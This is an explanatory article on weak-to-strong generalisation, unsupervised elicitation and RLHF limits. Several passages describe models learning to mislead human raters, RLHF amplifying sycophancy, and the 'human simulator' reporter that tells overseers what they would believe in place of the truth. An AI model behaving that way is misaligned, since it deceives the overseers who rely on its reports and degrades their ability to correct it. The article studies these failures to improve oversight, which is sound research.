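# Weak-to-strong generalisation and unsupervised elicitation as ways to align models smarter than their supervisors

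## What is the problem of supervising a model smarter than its supervisor?

Developers shape language models largely through human judgement. People write examples of good answers or pick the better of two, and developers then train the model to produce answers like these. This works as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. Weak-to-strong generalisation and unsupervised elicitation are two families of methods for when people can't, because the model has more knowledge of the task than they do. Weak-to-strong generalisation trains a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels, with the aim that the model's answers will be better than those labels. Unsupervised elicitation uses no outside labels and trains the model on answers that are coherent according to the model itself. Both belong to AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend.

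### How human feedback trains a model

An AI assistant starts out as a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. A base model has learned a great deal, but it has no particular tendency to be useful. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, because web pages often list questions together. Fine-tuning changes how the model behaves by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

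Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set the pattern for most later assistants with OpenAI's InstructGPT. They first fine-tuned the base model GPT-3 to imitate answers that people had written to about 13,000 prompts. The team's 40 contractors then ranked the model's own answers to some 33,000 prompts. The team used these rankings to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and predicts, as a number, how much the contractors would like that answer. In the last stage, the assistant answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The contractors preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than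 a hundred times its size.

Suppose a user asks for software to process bank transfers, and the model returns four thousand lines of code. A rater with an hour to review it reads the parts that look important, runs a few tests, finds nothing wrong and approves it. The reward model learns from thousands of verdicts like hers to predict which programs raters will approve, and the assistant learns to write programs that the reward model scores highly. The raters' opinion is the only measure of whether the programs are correct.

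In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors insert subtle bugs into model-written code and asked other contractors to review it. The reviewers came from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, reported a median of five years' experience with Python, and spent about fifty minutes on each item. They caught far fewer of the bugs than language models did. Their reviews were mostly shorter than the models', and they sometimes did not know the software library in question. A model trained to criticise answers also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as flawless. McAleese and colleagues thought that some people could surely have outperformed the models of 2024, which is fair, but those people were not supplying the labels.

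The gap between models and their human supervisors has grown since. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes the formal proof, which is 17 million lines long. In October 2026, *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) discussed 372 papers from an OpenAI release whose new ideas human mathematicians had yet to understand.

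Mathematics is an easier case, though, because a computer can check a formal proof without anyone reading it. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) write that a person supervising a model that produces a million lines of complicated code would need to judge whether the code follows the user's intentions, whether it is safe to run, and whether the model answers questions about it honestly. A proof checker can't settle those questions unless someone first specifies, precisely and completely, what the user wanted.

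### Errors with a pattern

If raters erred at random, a reward model with enough data would mostly average the errors away. Errors that follow a pattern do not average out. If no rater ever tries the bank software on an empty file, every program that crashes on empty files gets the same undeserved approval, and the reward model's training data contains nothing to correct it. Checking that several raters agree does not help when they all skip that test. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shared working conditions can push annotators' judgements the same way, so that their agreement is mistaken for quality.

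Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what optimisation does with such a bias. Their subject is sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a user's false belief, but the first part of the mathematics holds for any unwanted feature of an answer. In the idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by a weight e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is how hard training optimises, and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Let p be the share of the starting model's answers that have the unwanted feature. Let m₁ be the average weight of answers with the feature, m₀ the average weight of answers without it, and Z the average over all answers. Training then changes the share by

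p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

Suppose one program in ten has a hidden flaw, and the flawed programs look slightly better to raters (perhaps they are shorter because they skip a check), which gives them a weight of 2 against 1 for sound programs. After training, 18 per cent of programs are flawed. If every flawed program gets the same reward, doubling β raises their weight to 4 and their share to 31 per cent. The share grows because the flawed programs look better to raters. If raters merely missed the flaw and rewarded both kinds equally, the share would stay at ten per cent.

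That condition is common. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user pushes a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. When the team sampled several replies and kept the one with the highest reward, agreement rose with the number of samples on those prompts and fell on the rest. So human feedback made the replies better on most questions but worse on a large minority.

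The one experiment on programs themselves needs careful interpretation. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) imitated a hurried reviewer by rewarding a code model for programs that passed the two simplest tests. Ten students then had ten minutes per program to decide whether it was correct. They approved programs from the trained model at a rate 14.3 percentage points higher than programs from the model before this training, although the share of correct programs barely changed. The share that they misjudged rose from 31.3 to 45.7 per cent. The new programs were harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test that the students wrote.

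Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll checked the code behind these results for the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found serious faults. The set-up cut off roughly a third of the programming problems and capped solutions at a length that could by itself encourage dense, unreadable code. In a companion experiment on reading comprehension, it shortened the stories so much that about 87 per cent of the questions could not be answered from the text. With full stories, a newer model and some smaller changes, the same kind of training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent, and the apparent deception vanished. They did not rerun the programming experiment or the study with human judges, and they accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead. The incentive is therefore well supported, but Wen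 and colleagues' figures are probably not a reliable measure of the size of the effect.

### Teaching and eliciting

Raters can hope to supervise a model smarter than they are only if it can also learn what correct code is from other sources. Fine-tuning can then elicit that knowledge, which means getting the model to use what it already has, rather than teach it knowledge or skills it lacks. A student who has never seen calculus needs a teacher who knows calculus, but a student who already knows it needs only to be told to use it.

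InstructGPT already looked more like the second student. Ouyang and colleagues report that it could answer questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages, though both were very rare in the fine-tuning data. It almost certainly didn't learn those languages from the roughly 13,000 demonstrations, most of which were in English.

A base model may have some notion of whether a program works because its training text contains programs followed by error messages, user complaints and corrected versions. Predicting what comes next is easier for a network that keeps track internally of whether the preceding code was broken. The same goes for factual claims, since a false one is more likely to be followed by a correction. Burns and colleagues similarly argue that a model able to write complicated code should also have some grasp of whether the code does what the user asked.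 They call this an intuition, and the network might instead track only what people *think* of the code.

Some evidence suggests that a model has the ability before anyone trains it for the task. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tested base models on judging factual claims, solutions to maths problems and the quality of assistants' replies. When asked directly, the models often did no better than guessing. After training on labels they had generated themselves, they matched the results of training on golden labels, the reference answers that a benchmark treats as correct, on the factual claims and the maths. Because this training used no outside answers, it is unlikely to have taught the models the facts or the arithmetic. On another task, identifying which of two blog posts a man had written, the elicited model was right 80 per cent of the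 time and human annotators about 60 per cent, so human labels would have been a worse guide. However, somebody had an answer key to check the results against in each of these tasks.

### The human simulator

Latent knowledge is what a model represents internally but may not report. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, gave the standard account of why it is hard to elicit. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes a plan of action and forecasts what the security camera will show. Under some plans, a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that it still shows the diamond in place. A person watching the screen can't distinguish these plans from ones that keep the diamond safe. The predictor must represent the difference, because it could forecast the false image only by modelling the tampering.

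The natural remedy is for the developers to add a reporter, an extra output that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that its answers stay honest in the other cases.

Two different reporters would pass that training. One, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator, puts into words what the predictor represents about the diamond. The other, the human simulator, reports what a person would believe after watching the video. For the bank software, a direct translator says whether the code works, while a human simulator says whether the rater would conclude that it works. The two give the same answers on every program the rater can judge correctly, so training on those programs can't distinguish them. Their answers differ only on programs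 with flaws the rater can't detect, which are the only programs where anyone needs the model's help. If the rater makes even one mistake in the training data, the human simulator has the lower training loss because it reproduces the mistake.

Better data do not remove the problem, because a reporter can still fit the data by simulating a better reviewer. If the engineer who planted a bug supplies the label, the label is right even where reviewers would miss the bug, but a reporter that simulates an exceptionally thorough reviewer would also give that label. Similarly, if the reviewers have AI assistants, the reporter can simulate assisted reviewers. Christiano and colleagues add that gradient descent, the automatic procedure that adjusts a network's weights, may acquire some knowledge with far less effort than any process of explaining it to people would take. In that case, people could not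 come to understand everything the network knows with a reasonable amount of effort.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalise the argument as theorems. They distinguish truthfulness, which is saying what is true, from honesty, which is saying what is most probable according to one's own model of the world. They also generalise the human simulator to an "evaluation simulator", which reports whatever the source of feedback would conclude. Their first result on feedback is that if raters make mistakes that a model can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally on their feedback is dishonest. The second is that if raters make no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, a training method with no preference among agents that perform equally well may produce the simulator, and no amount of flawless feedback rules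 this out.

The first theorem covers only agents that score perfectly, so it does not apply to a model that never quite fits its raters' mistakes. The second assumes a training method that favours neither reporter, but gradient descent finds some solutions more readily than others, so real training may favour one. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible that translation would be easy to learn, because the predictor already understands the situation. But a model that has read an enormous amount of human writing also has a good picture of what humans believe, which a simulator could use. In their report, they look for methods that work in the worst case, so one plausible failure is enough to reject a method. They do not claim that the simulator is the more likely outcome. Experiments are needed to find out which reporter a given kind of training produces.

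Researchers have responded in four ways. Weak-to-strong generalisation trains the strong model on the flawed labels and relies on it not to reproduce their errors. Unsupervised elicitation uses no outside labels, so the model has no rater's mistakes to copy. Easy-to-hard generalisation trains only on problems that people can label reliably, in the hope that the behaviour carries over to hard ones. Scalable oversight instead improves the supervisor's judgement, as McAleese and colleagues did when they gave code reviewers a model's list of suspected bugs.

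## How does a strong model learn from a weaker model's labels?

Measuring how well a model learns from flawed labels requires correct answers, which nobody has for work that people can't judge. In December 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI avoided this problem by substituting less capable models for both parties, with a small language model in place of the human rater and a large one in place of the superhuman model. They chose tasks with known answers, withheld those answers from the large model during training, and used them afterwards to grade it.

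### The set-up and its measure

All the language models in the study came from the GPT-4 family, and GPT-4 itself was the largest. They shared its architecture and pretraining data, but their training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. A "GPT-2-level" model is a small member of this family that is roughly as capable as the older GPT-2. All were base models that had not been through RLHF.

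One of the datasets, SciQ, pairs science questions with proposed answers, and the model has to decide whether each answer is correct. The experiment has three steps:

1. The team splits the data in half and fine-tunes a small model on the first half, with golden labels. This model is the weak supervisor. It then labels the second half, giving each proposed answer a probability of being correct. Some of these labels are wrong.
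2. The team fine-tunes a large model on the second half, using the supervisor's labels in place of the golden ones. This model is the strong student.
3. The team fine-tunes another copy of the same large model on golden labels. Its score is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the model can do when it applies everything it knows to the task.

All three models then answer fresh test questions. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, compares their scores:

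PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor).

Suppose the supervisor gets 60 per cent of the test questions right, the student 72 per cent and the ceiling model 80 per cent. The student covers 12 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so the PGR is 0.6. A student that copied its supervisor's answers, errors included, would have a PGR of 0, and one that did worse than its supervisor would have a negative PGR.

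Because PGR is a share of a gap, a higher PGR doesn't always mean a better model. Burns and colleagues also ran the experiment with photographs, using AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise two newer vision models. AlexNet was right 56.6 per cent of the time. The weaker student reached 60.7 per cent against a ceiling of 63.7, a PGR of 0.58. The stronger one reached 64.2 per cent against a ceiling of 74.9, so its PGR was only 0.42 although it made fewer mistakes. Both students had seen only unlabelled images in pretraining, so a student can beat its supervisor even when its pretraining included no labels for the task.

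### What plain fine-tuning recovered

The main experiments covered 22 language datasets, chess puzzles and the data used to train ChatGPT's reward models. The language datasets dealt with subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of tweets. They were recast as yes-or-no questions with about equal numbers of each answer, so that guessing scores 50 per cent. On all three kinds of task, the student scored higher than its supervisor in almost every combination of model sizes.

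The gains were largest on the language datasets, where the student recovered more than 20 per cent of the gap even when it was far larger than its supervisor. PGR rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student, and was often above 50 per cent for the largest students. Burns and colleagues say that GPT-4 recovered about half the gap with a GPT-2-level supervisor, but their detailed results show a lower median of about 25 per cent for the smallest supervisor and the largest student.

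In the chess puzzles, the model reads the moves of a game so far and has to give the best next move. The supervisor's label is the move it thinks best. PGR could exceed 40 per cent when supervisor and student were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest supervisors. For a given supervisor, it fell as the student grew. After training on labels from a much weaker model, some large students solved fewer puzzles than they had before fine-tuning. PGR doesn't measure this harm because it compares the student only with its supervisor and its ceiling.

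Reward modelling is the task closest to real alignment work. The model sees two replies to a user and predicts which one a human rater preferred. Plain fine-tuning usually recovered about 10 per cent of the gap and almost never more than 20 per cent, even when supervisor and student were fairly close in size. Since RLHF optimises an assistant against this kind of model, Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models. The golden labels here are human preferences, so even a student that recovered the whole gap would inherit any biases the raters had.

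Preference data remained difficult. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two of them spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a newer set of chat preferences and reached a PGR of at most 0.23. They then gave the same problem to AI agents, which reached 0.97.

### A loss that lets the student disagree

Plain fine-tuning rewards the student for matching the supervisor's label, right or wrong. Burns and colleagues wanted the student to pick up the task from the labels without also picking up the mistakes. Their most successful change was an auxiliary confidence loss, a second term in the quantity that training minimises:

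L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂_t(x)).

Here x is a question, f(x) is the student's current probability for "yes", and f_w(x) is the supervisor's. CE stands for cross-entropy, a penalty that is smallest when the student's probability equals the target. f̂_t(x) is the student's prediction after rounding, which is 1 if f(x) is above a threshold t and 0 otherwise. The weight α sets how much this rounded prediction counts. Together, the two terms have the same effect as training on the single target (1 − α) · f_w(x) + α · f̂_t(x).

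Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8. Plain fine-tuning pulls the student towards 0.3. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, which slightly raises the student's confidence instead. The formula does this whether or not the student is right. If the supervisor correctly gives 0.7 and the student wrongly gives 0.2, the target is 0.175, which reinforces the student's mistake. The loss therefore helps only if the student is right more often than the supervisor when they disagree.

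The weight α on the student's own predictions starts at zero and rises steadily over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. So at first the student learns the task almost entirely from the labels, and its own predictions begin to count later.

A student could satisfy the second term by giving the same confident answer to every question. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues reset the threshold t for every batch of examples so that exactly half of the predictions fell above it. This works because half of the answers in these datasets are "yes". For datasets with a different mix, one would have to estimate the proportions from the supervisor's labels. The team says this balancing is practical only for classification with a few possible answers, so it would not carry over directly to a model that writes code.

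With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent, and on many datasets the student came close to its ceiling. In OpenAI's summary, Burns and colleagues say that GPT-4 trained this way by a GPT-2-level model typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. They add that the method did not work on ChatGPT preference data. The confidence loss was also slightly worse than plain fine-tuning for the smaller students, and on some datasets it made no difference or made performance worse.

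Outsiders could check only part of this, because they had no access to the GPT-4 family. EleutherAI, a research group that works with open models, used Qwen1.5 0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, to supervise Llama 3 8B, which has eight billion. Trained with the confidence loss, the student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets where there was room to improve. On 16 of the 21, it also beat a student trained by plain fine-tuning, but its average advantage was too small to rule out chance. This is consistent with the original result, because by EleutherAI's estimate, models of these sizes fall in a part of the original graphs where the confidence loss also made little difference. OpenAI's large gain came from the experiments with the widest gaps between supervisor and student.

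Burns and colleagues tried many other changes, most of them standard remedies for noisy labels or overfitting. They penalised large weights, updated only a small part of the network, averaged the weights during training, added random noise to the labels, and rewarded the student for answering rephrased questions consistently. None of these reliably beat plain fine-tuning, although they did not tune the methods carefully. They also tried keeping only the 5 to 20 per cent of examples on which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when only about 60 per cent of the labels were correct, but stopped helping once 70 to 80 per cent were.

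### Smaller steps and a more familiar task

An old proposal in alignment is for people to align a model slightly smarter than themselves, then have that model help align a smarter one, and so on. Size bootstrapping is an experimental version of this, in which a small model M₁ labels data to train a somewhat larger model M₂, which then labels new data for M₃, until the chain reaches the largest model. Burns and colleagues placed two intermediate model sizes between the first supervisor and the final student and used 50,000 new chess puzzles at each step.

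The chain worked in chess. With a single jump, the student's accuracy levelled off as the gap widened, but with the chain it kept rising, and the largest students gained most. Early trials showed only small improvements on the language datasets and none in reward modelling. Burns and colleagues find this unsurprising, because chess was the only one of the three tasks where PGR shrank as the gap grew, and so the only one where several small gaps were likely to work better than a big one. That explanation fits the results, but the chain still did nothing for reward modelling, the task where plain fine-tuning was weakest.

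EleutherAI tried a chain in which every model was the same size. Once the student outperformed its supervisor, it relabelled its own training data, and a fresh copy of the same model learned from the new labels. Two rounds of this produced no consistent improvement.

For reward modelling, Burns and colleagues had more success with generative fine-tuning. The student first trains to predict the next word in the conversations, as in pretraining, with no indication of which reply the raters preferred. It then trains on the weak labels. The first stage is meant to make the task more salient, so that the model more readily picks up the concept the labels are about. Earlier researchers had found that a model trained to predict the text of online reviews develops a clear internal representation of whether a review is favourable, without being explicitly trained to do so. Training on conversations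 might similarly produce a clear representation of a reply's quality.

This step raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even though Burns and colleagues gave the ceiling model the same preparation. The theoretical paper *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) interprets the step as focusing the model on inputs that belong to the task. The step may also have helped in a simpler way, because some of the replies came from people or stronger models, and the student might have learned from the text itself what a good reply looks like. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this possible leak.

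Two further experiments suggest how easily the relevant knowledge could be elicited. The first replaced fine-tuning with a prompt containing five weakly labelled examples. Small students did badly, but on seven of the language datasets the largest ones did about as well as with plain fine-tuning, or better. For these models, five examples were enough to convey the task, even with errors in the labels. Fine-tuning with the confidence loss still generally did better than prompting.

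The second experiment used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activations without changing the network. On a selection of language datasets, a probe trained with golden labels on the untouched base model was right 72 per cent of the time, while full fine-tuning on golden labels reached 82 per cent. When the team first fine-tuned the model on weak labels and then trained the probe with golden labels, the probe reached 78 per cent, noticeably better than the fine-tuned student's own answers. Training on flawed labels had thus made correct and incorrect answers easier to tell apart inside the network than in its output. Building this probe requires golden labels, but the result indicates that the student's answers understate what it has learned.

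### How much does the student copy?

A student trained with plain fine-tuning on unlimited weak labels would eventually become a perfect copy of its supervisor, with a PGR of zero. It outperforms the supervisor only because training ends before that point. Burns and colleagues therefore measured how closely the students had copied their supervisors.

When a student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on golden labels often rose at first and then began to fall well before the end of the first epoch, which is one pass through the data. The student was overfitting by learning the supervisor's pattern of mistakes, which holds for new questions as well as old ones, whereas models ordinarily overfit by memorising examples they have seen many times.

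Stopping training at the right moment would avoid some of this. When Burns and colleagues used golden labels to choose when to stop, PGR in reward modelling rose by about 5 percentage points. On the language datasets, PGR was about 15 points higher than at the end of training, and 10 points higher than when they chose the stopping point by agreement with the weak labels. They call using golden labels this way "cheating", since a real supervisor would have none. Combined with generative fine-tuning, it would bring PGR in reward modelling to between 30 and 40 per cent, an estimate of what a better stopping rule might achieve. The stopping point mattered less with the confidence loss. For large gaps on the language datasets, choosing it with golden labels instead of weak labels raised PGR by about 15 points under plain fine-tuning, but by only about 5 with the confidence loss.

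A second measure is how often the student agrees with the supervisor. Suppose the supervisor is right on 70 per cent of the questions and the student gives the same answer as the supervisor on 80 per cent. Even if the student matches every correct answer, it must also repeat the supervisor's errors on at least 10 questions in every hundred, which is a third of those errors. With plain fine-tuning, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy on all three kinds of task. The confidence loss lowered agreement, mainly on questions that the supervisor had got wrong.

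Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller students did. This was unexpected, because a larger network has more capacity to fit any labels it receives. Burns and colleagues suggest that the errors of smaller models may be hard for pretrained models to fit, at least with limited data. If so, the trend might not continue when people do the labelling, because language models learn from human writing and could predict human errors much more easily.

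Some artificial experiments support this worry. The team gave a supervisor access to only some of the student's internal features, so that the student could reproduce its judgements exactly. The student then improved very little on its supervisor. When the team flipped correct labels at random until they were as inaccurate as the supervisor's, the student did far better than the labels it had trained on. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a related result for simple linear students: a supervisor's value depends on which of its errors the student inherits, so accuracy alone does not determine that value.

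In the harshest test, the team added a sentence to every prompt that stated the supervisor's verdict and asked for the student's opinion. A student could match its training labels perfectly by repeating that verdict, and most students apparently did. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning, and from around 0.8 to about 0.05 with the confidence loss. A few datasets still showed a real gain with the confidence loss, but on most of them nearly all the benefit disappeared. The added sentence made the labels easier for the student to predict, but didn't change the student's knowledge or the labels' accuracy.

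### What the methods of 2026 add

Some recent methods return to discarding bad labels. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) trains a separate small network to predict which of a weak model's answers are correct. The weak model first answers questions from a dataset with ground-truth labels. For each answer, the network receives the weak model's internal activations at the last word and learns to predict whether the answer is right. It then scores the weak model's answers on a different, unlabelled dataset, and the student trains only on those with the highest scores.

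In one test, the weak model was OLMo2-1B, which got 43.1 per cent of a set of science and common-sense questions right. The student, OLMo2-7B, scored 65.1 per cent with no training, 69.3 after training on randomly chosen weak labels, 73.7 with the filter and 73.8 with golden labels. Choosing the weak model's most confident labels gave 69.2, no better than choosing at random. Burns and colleagues also had disappointing results with confidence. This suggests that the activations contain evidence about correctness that the weak model's stated probabilities do not.

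Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure success differently from Burns and colleagues. Their "recovery" starts from the untrained student's score instead of the weak supervisor's, and is 48 per cent for the random labels and 99 per cent for the filtered ones. PGR, which starts from the weak supervisor's score of 43.1, would be 85 per cent for the random labels and 72 per cent for the untrained student. The two measures therefore can't be compared directly, and a high PGR may mostly reflect ability that the student had without any supervision.

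The filter mattered less in mathematics. A student that solved 18.9 per cent of a set of competition problems before training solved 26.0 per cent after training on randomly chosen solutions from a weak model, 26.6 per cent with the filter and 27.4 per cent with golden labels. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on weak solutions, whether or not they were filtered. The filter also works less well when the form of the task changes, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess, and it always needs golden labels for some related task. It still allows a new version of size bootstrapping, in which each trained student becomes the next supervisor and the filter removes doubtful labels at every step. Uzunoğlu and colleagues report that, as the students get larger, these chains outperform training the strong model directly on the weak model's labels.

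In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) keep all the labels but weight them unequally. They train a small model on part of a set of human preferences, let it label the rest, and multiply the strong model's loss on each pair of replies by the small model's confidence. The weight is 0 when the small model rates both replies equally and approaches 1 when it strongly prefers one. In their tests, this did better with 20 per cent of the human labels than standard training did with all of them.

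That result is not directly comparable with the poor 2023 figures for reward modelling, because the two teams measured different things. Burns and colleagues counted how often the student predicted the human raters' choice. Afzali and colleagues counted how often another reward model scored the trained model's replies higher than its earlier ones, and they ran each experiment once. Their score could be high even if the replies were no better, if the small labeller and the reward model favour the same superficial features. They present their method mainly as a way to save on human annotation, and it does not address the case where human annotators are wrong.

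Another group of methods does not use the weak model's labels. *Allspark* (2026) observes that recent weak-to-strong methods often transfer a change that the weak model has learned, without the rest of its behaviour. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers is slow for a large model, because the model has to write a great many solutions during training. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) therefore run the reinforcement learning on a small model and then try to transfer what it has learned to a larger one.

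The usual way to pass on a teacher's skill is on-policy distillation. The student writes its own solutions, and training moves its probabilities at each word towards the teacher's. A weak teacher can make the student worse. One student with seven billion parameters solved 56.7 per cent of the problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. After imitating a smaller teacher that solved 51.3 per cent, it solved only about 50 per cent, having picked up the teacher's limitations along with its skill.

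Direct on-policy distillation compares the small model after reinforcement learning with the same model before it, and applies only the difference to the student. In the idealised account of RLHF that Shapira and colleagues used, training multiplies the probability of each answer by a weight that depends on its reward. Dividing the probability after training by the probability before it therefore recovers the weight, up to a constant. The student's ideal new probabilities are then

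new ∝ student × (after / before)^(1/λ),

where λ sets how closely the student has to stay to its starting point. Suppose a problem can be approached in a right way and a wrong way, and reinforcement learning raises the small model's probability of the right one from 0.2 to 0.4. The large student already gives it 0.5. Imitation would drag the student down to 0.4. The ratio, however, is 2 for the right approach and 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 for the wrong one. With λ at 1, multiplying and rescaling takes the student from 0.5 up to 0.73, although the small model still prefers the wrong approach.

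With this method the same seven-billion-parameter student improved from 56.7 to 63.1 per cent, and another student that already scored far above the teacher rose from 72.5 to 77.6. After the small model was trained, the transfer took about four hours on eight graphics processors. The method was less reliable on long solutions. When Feng and colleagues let the student write up to 6,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) during training instead of 2,000, it ended up slightly worse. They think both versions of the small model perform poorly late in a long solution, so the difference between them means little.

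Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a similar method in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*. They subtract one weak model's scores for each possible next word from another's, add the difference to the scores of the student's own base model, and train the student towards the sum. When the pair was a small model before and after reinforcement learning, an eight-billion-parameter student improved from 17.0 to 51.8 per cent on competition mathematics, against 48.8 for the small expert (the model after reinforcement learning) and 46.5 for a student that simply imitated the expert. On programming it stayed just below the expert. The pair can also be two base models of different sizes with no further training. Both were weaker than the student, but it still improved in mathematics, from 17.0 to 23.0 per cent. No one supplies answers in this version, and the student learns by moving further in the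 direction that separates the larger weak model from the smaller.

In *CritICL*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) improve a large model's answers without training it. They collect wrong solutions from small models, have another model write a critique of each, and put a handful of the critiques into the large model's prompt. With this method, a model with 32 billion parameters averaged 49.8 per cent accuracy on mathematics, compared with 46.0 per cent when given ordinary worked examples. That was about the same as a majority vote over seven attempts, and it took less computation.

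Feng, Yu and Wu and their colleagues all use "weak-to-strong" to mean raising a model's capability efficiently, not overseeing it. In most of their experiments, the useful signal originally came from mathematics and programming problems with reliable answers. The weak model was weak only because it was small, whereas a human rating complicated code is sometimes wrong about what is good. Transferring what a small model learned to a large one does not remove the rater's errors. According to Feng and colleagues' derivation, the large model ends up optimising the reward that shaped the small one. If that reward came from raters who never test a program on an empty file, the large model would learn to satisfy those same raters.

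## Why can a student outperform the labels it was trained on?

A student improves on its supervisor when the supervisor's correct labels are easier to learn than the mistaken ones. Whether they are easier depends more on what the mistakes have in common than on how many there are.

Suppose two reviewers each label the same 1,000 programs as working or broken, and each gets 200 wrong. One is careless and presses the wrong button at random. The other is careful but never tries an empty file, so approves 200 programs that crash on one. A student model is then trained on each reviewer's labels. About four in five of the careless reviewer's labels are right for any kind of program, so the student fits them best by learning the true answer. To reproduce the mistakes, it would have to memorise 200 unrelated programs, which would not help it predict the next mistake. The careful reviewer's student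 can reproduce the mistakes by learning one rule, that crashes on empty files don't count, which fits all 1,000 labels and carries over to new programs. With enough data, the careless reviewer's student could get nearly everything right, while the other student would stay at about 80 per cent.

Burns and colleagues ran a version of this comparison. They flipped enough golden labels to match a weak model's error rate, but varied which questions had their labels flipped: a random set, the longest, the shortest, or those on which the ceiling model was least sure or most confidently correct. The students' results varied widely although the labels were equally accurate. When the errors fell on the longest questions, students quickly learned to reproduce them. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training. The team also added random flips to the labels of a supervisor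 that the student could imitate exactly. The student's accuracy returned roughly to that supervisor's level, so it had removed the random errors and kept the rest.

Small language models fall between these extremes as supervisors, since their students copied some of their errors but not all. Theorists have tried to work out how much of a supervisor's error a student avoids, and under what conditions.

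### The misfit bound

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned part of this intuition into an inequality. It concerns tasks where the answer is a number, such as how soluble a molecule is, and measures error as the average squared difference from the true answer. Let t be the function that gives the true answer to every question, w the weak supervisor's function and s the student's. E stands for the average over all questions, and V is the set of functions that fine-tuning could turn the student into. The derivation needs three assumptions:

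- V is convex, which means that a blend of any two functions in V, in any proportion, is also in V. This holds if fine-tuning changes only the last, linear layer of the network.
- Training finds the function in V that is closest to the supervisor's. Mathematicians call this the projection of w onto V.
- The true function t is in V, so the student could get every answer right if it had the right labels.

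Since w − t = (w − s) + (s − t), squaring and averaging gives

E(w − t)² = E(w − s)² + E(s − t)² + 2E[(w − s)(s − t)].

The result follows if the last term isn't negative. To check this, move the student a small fraction a of the way towards the truth. The new function is a blend of s and t, so it is still in V, and its squared distance from the supervisor is

E(w − s)² + 2aE[(w − s)(s − t)] + a²E(s − t)².

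Nothing in V is closer to the supervisor than s, so this distance can't be smaller than E(w − s)². When a is tiny, the a² term is negligible next to the term before it, so that term can't be negative. Dropping it from the first equation leaves

E(s − t)² ≤ E(w − t)² − E(w − s)².

The student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the squared distance between their answers, which Charikar and colleagues call the misfit. If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.08, the student's error is at most 0.22. The misfit comes from the parts of the supervisor's answers that the student could not reproduce. Those parts must be errors, because the student could have reproduced the truth. If the student can reproduce all of the supervisor's mistakes, the misfit is zero and the bound does not guarantee any improvement.

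Li and Cai show that a linear student inherits in full the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent and loses the rest. In one of their examples, supervisors with the same average squared error of 5 produce a student with an error of 3 if their large errors lie outside what the student can represent, and 6 otherwise. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) reports a similar division in linear regression, where errors pass one-to-one into the part of the problem that the student learns, and the student filters out much of the noise elsewhere.

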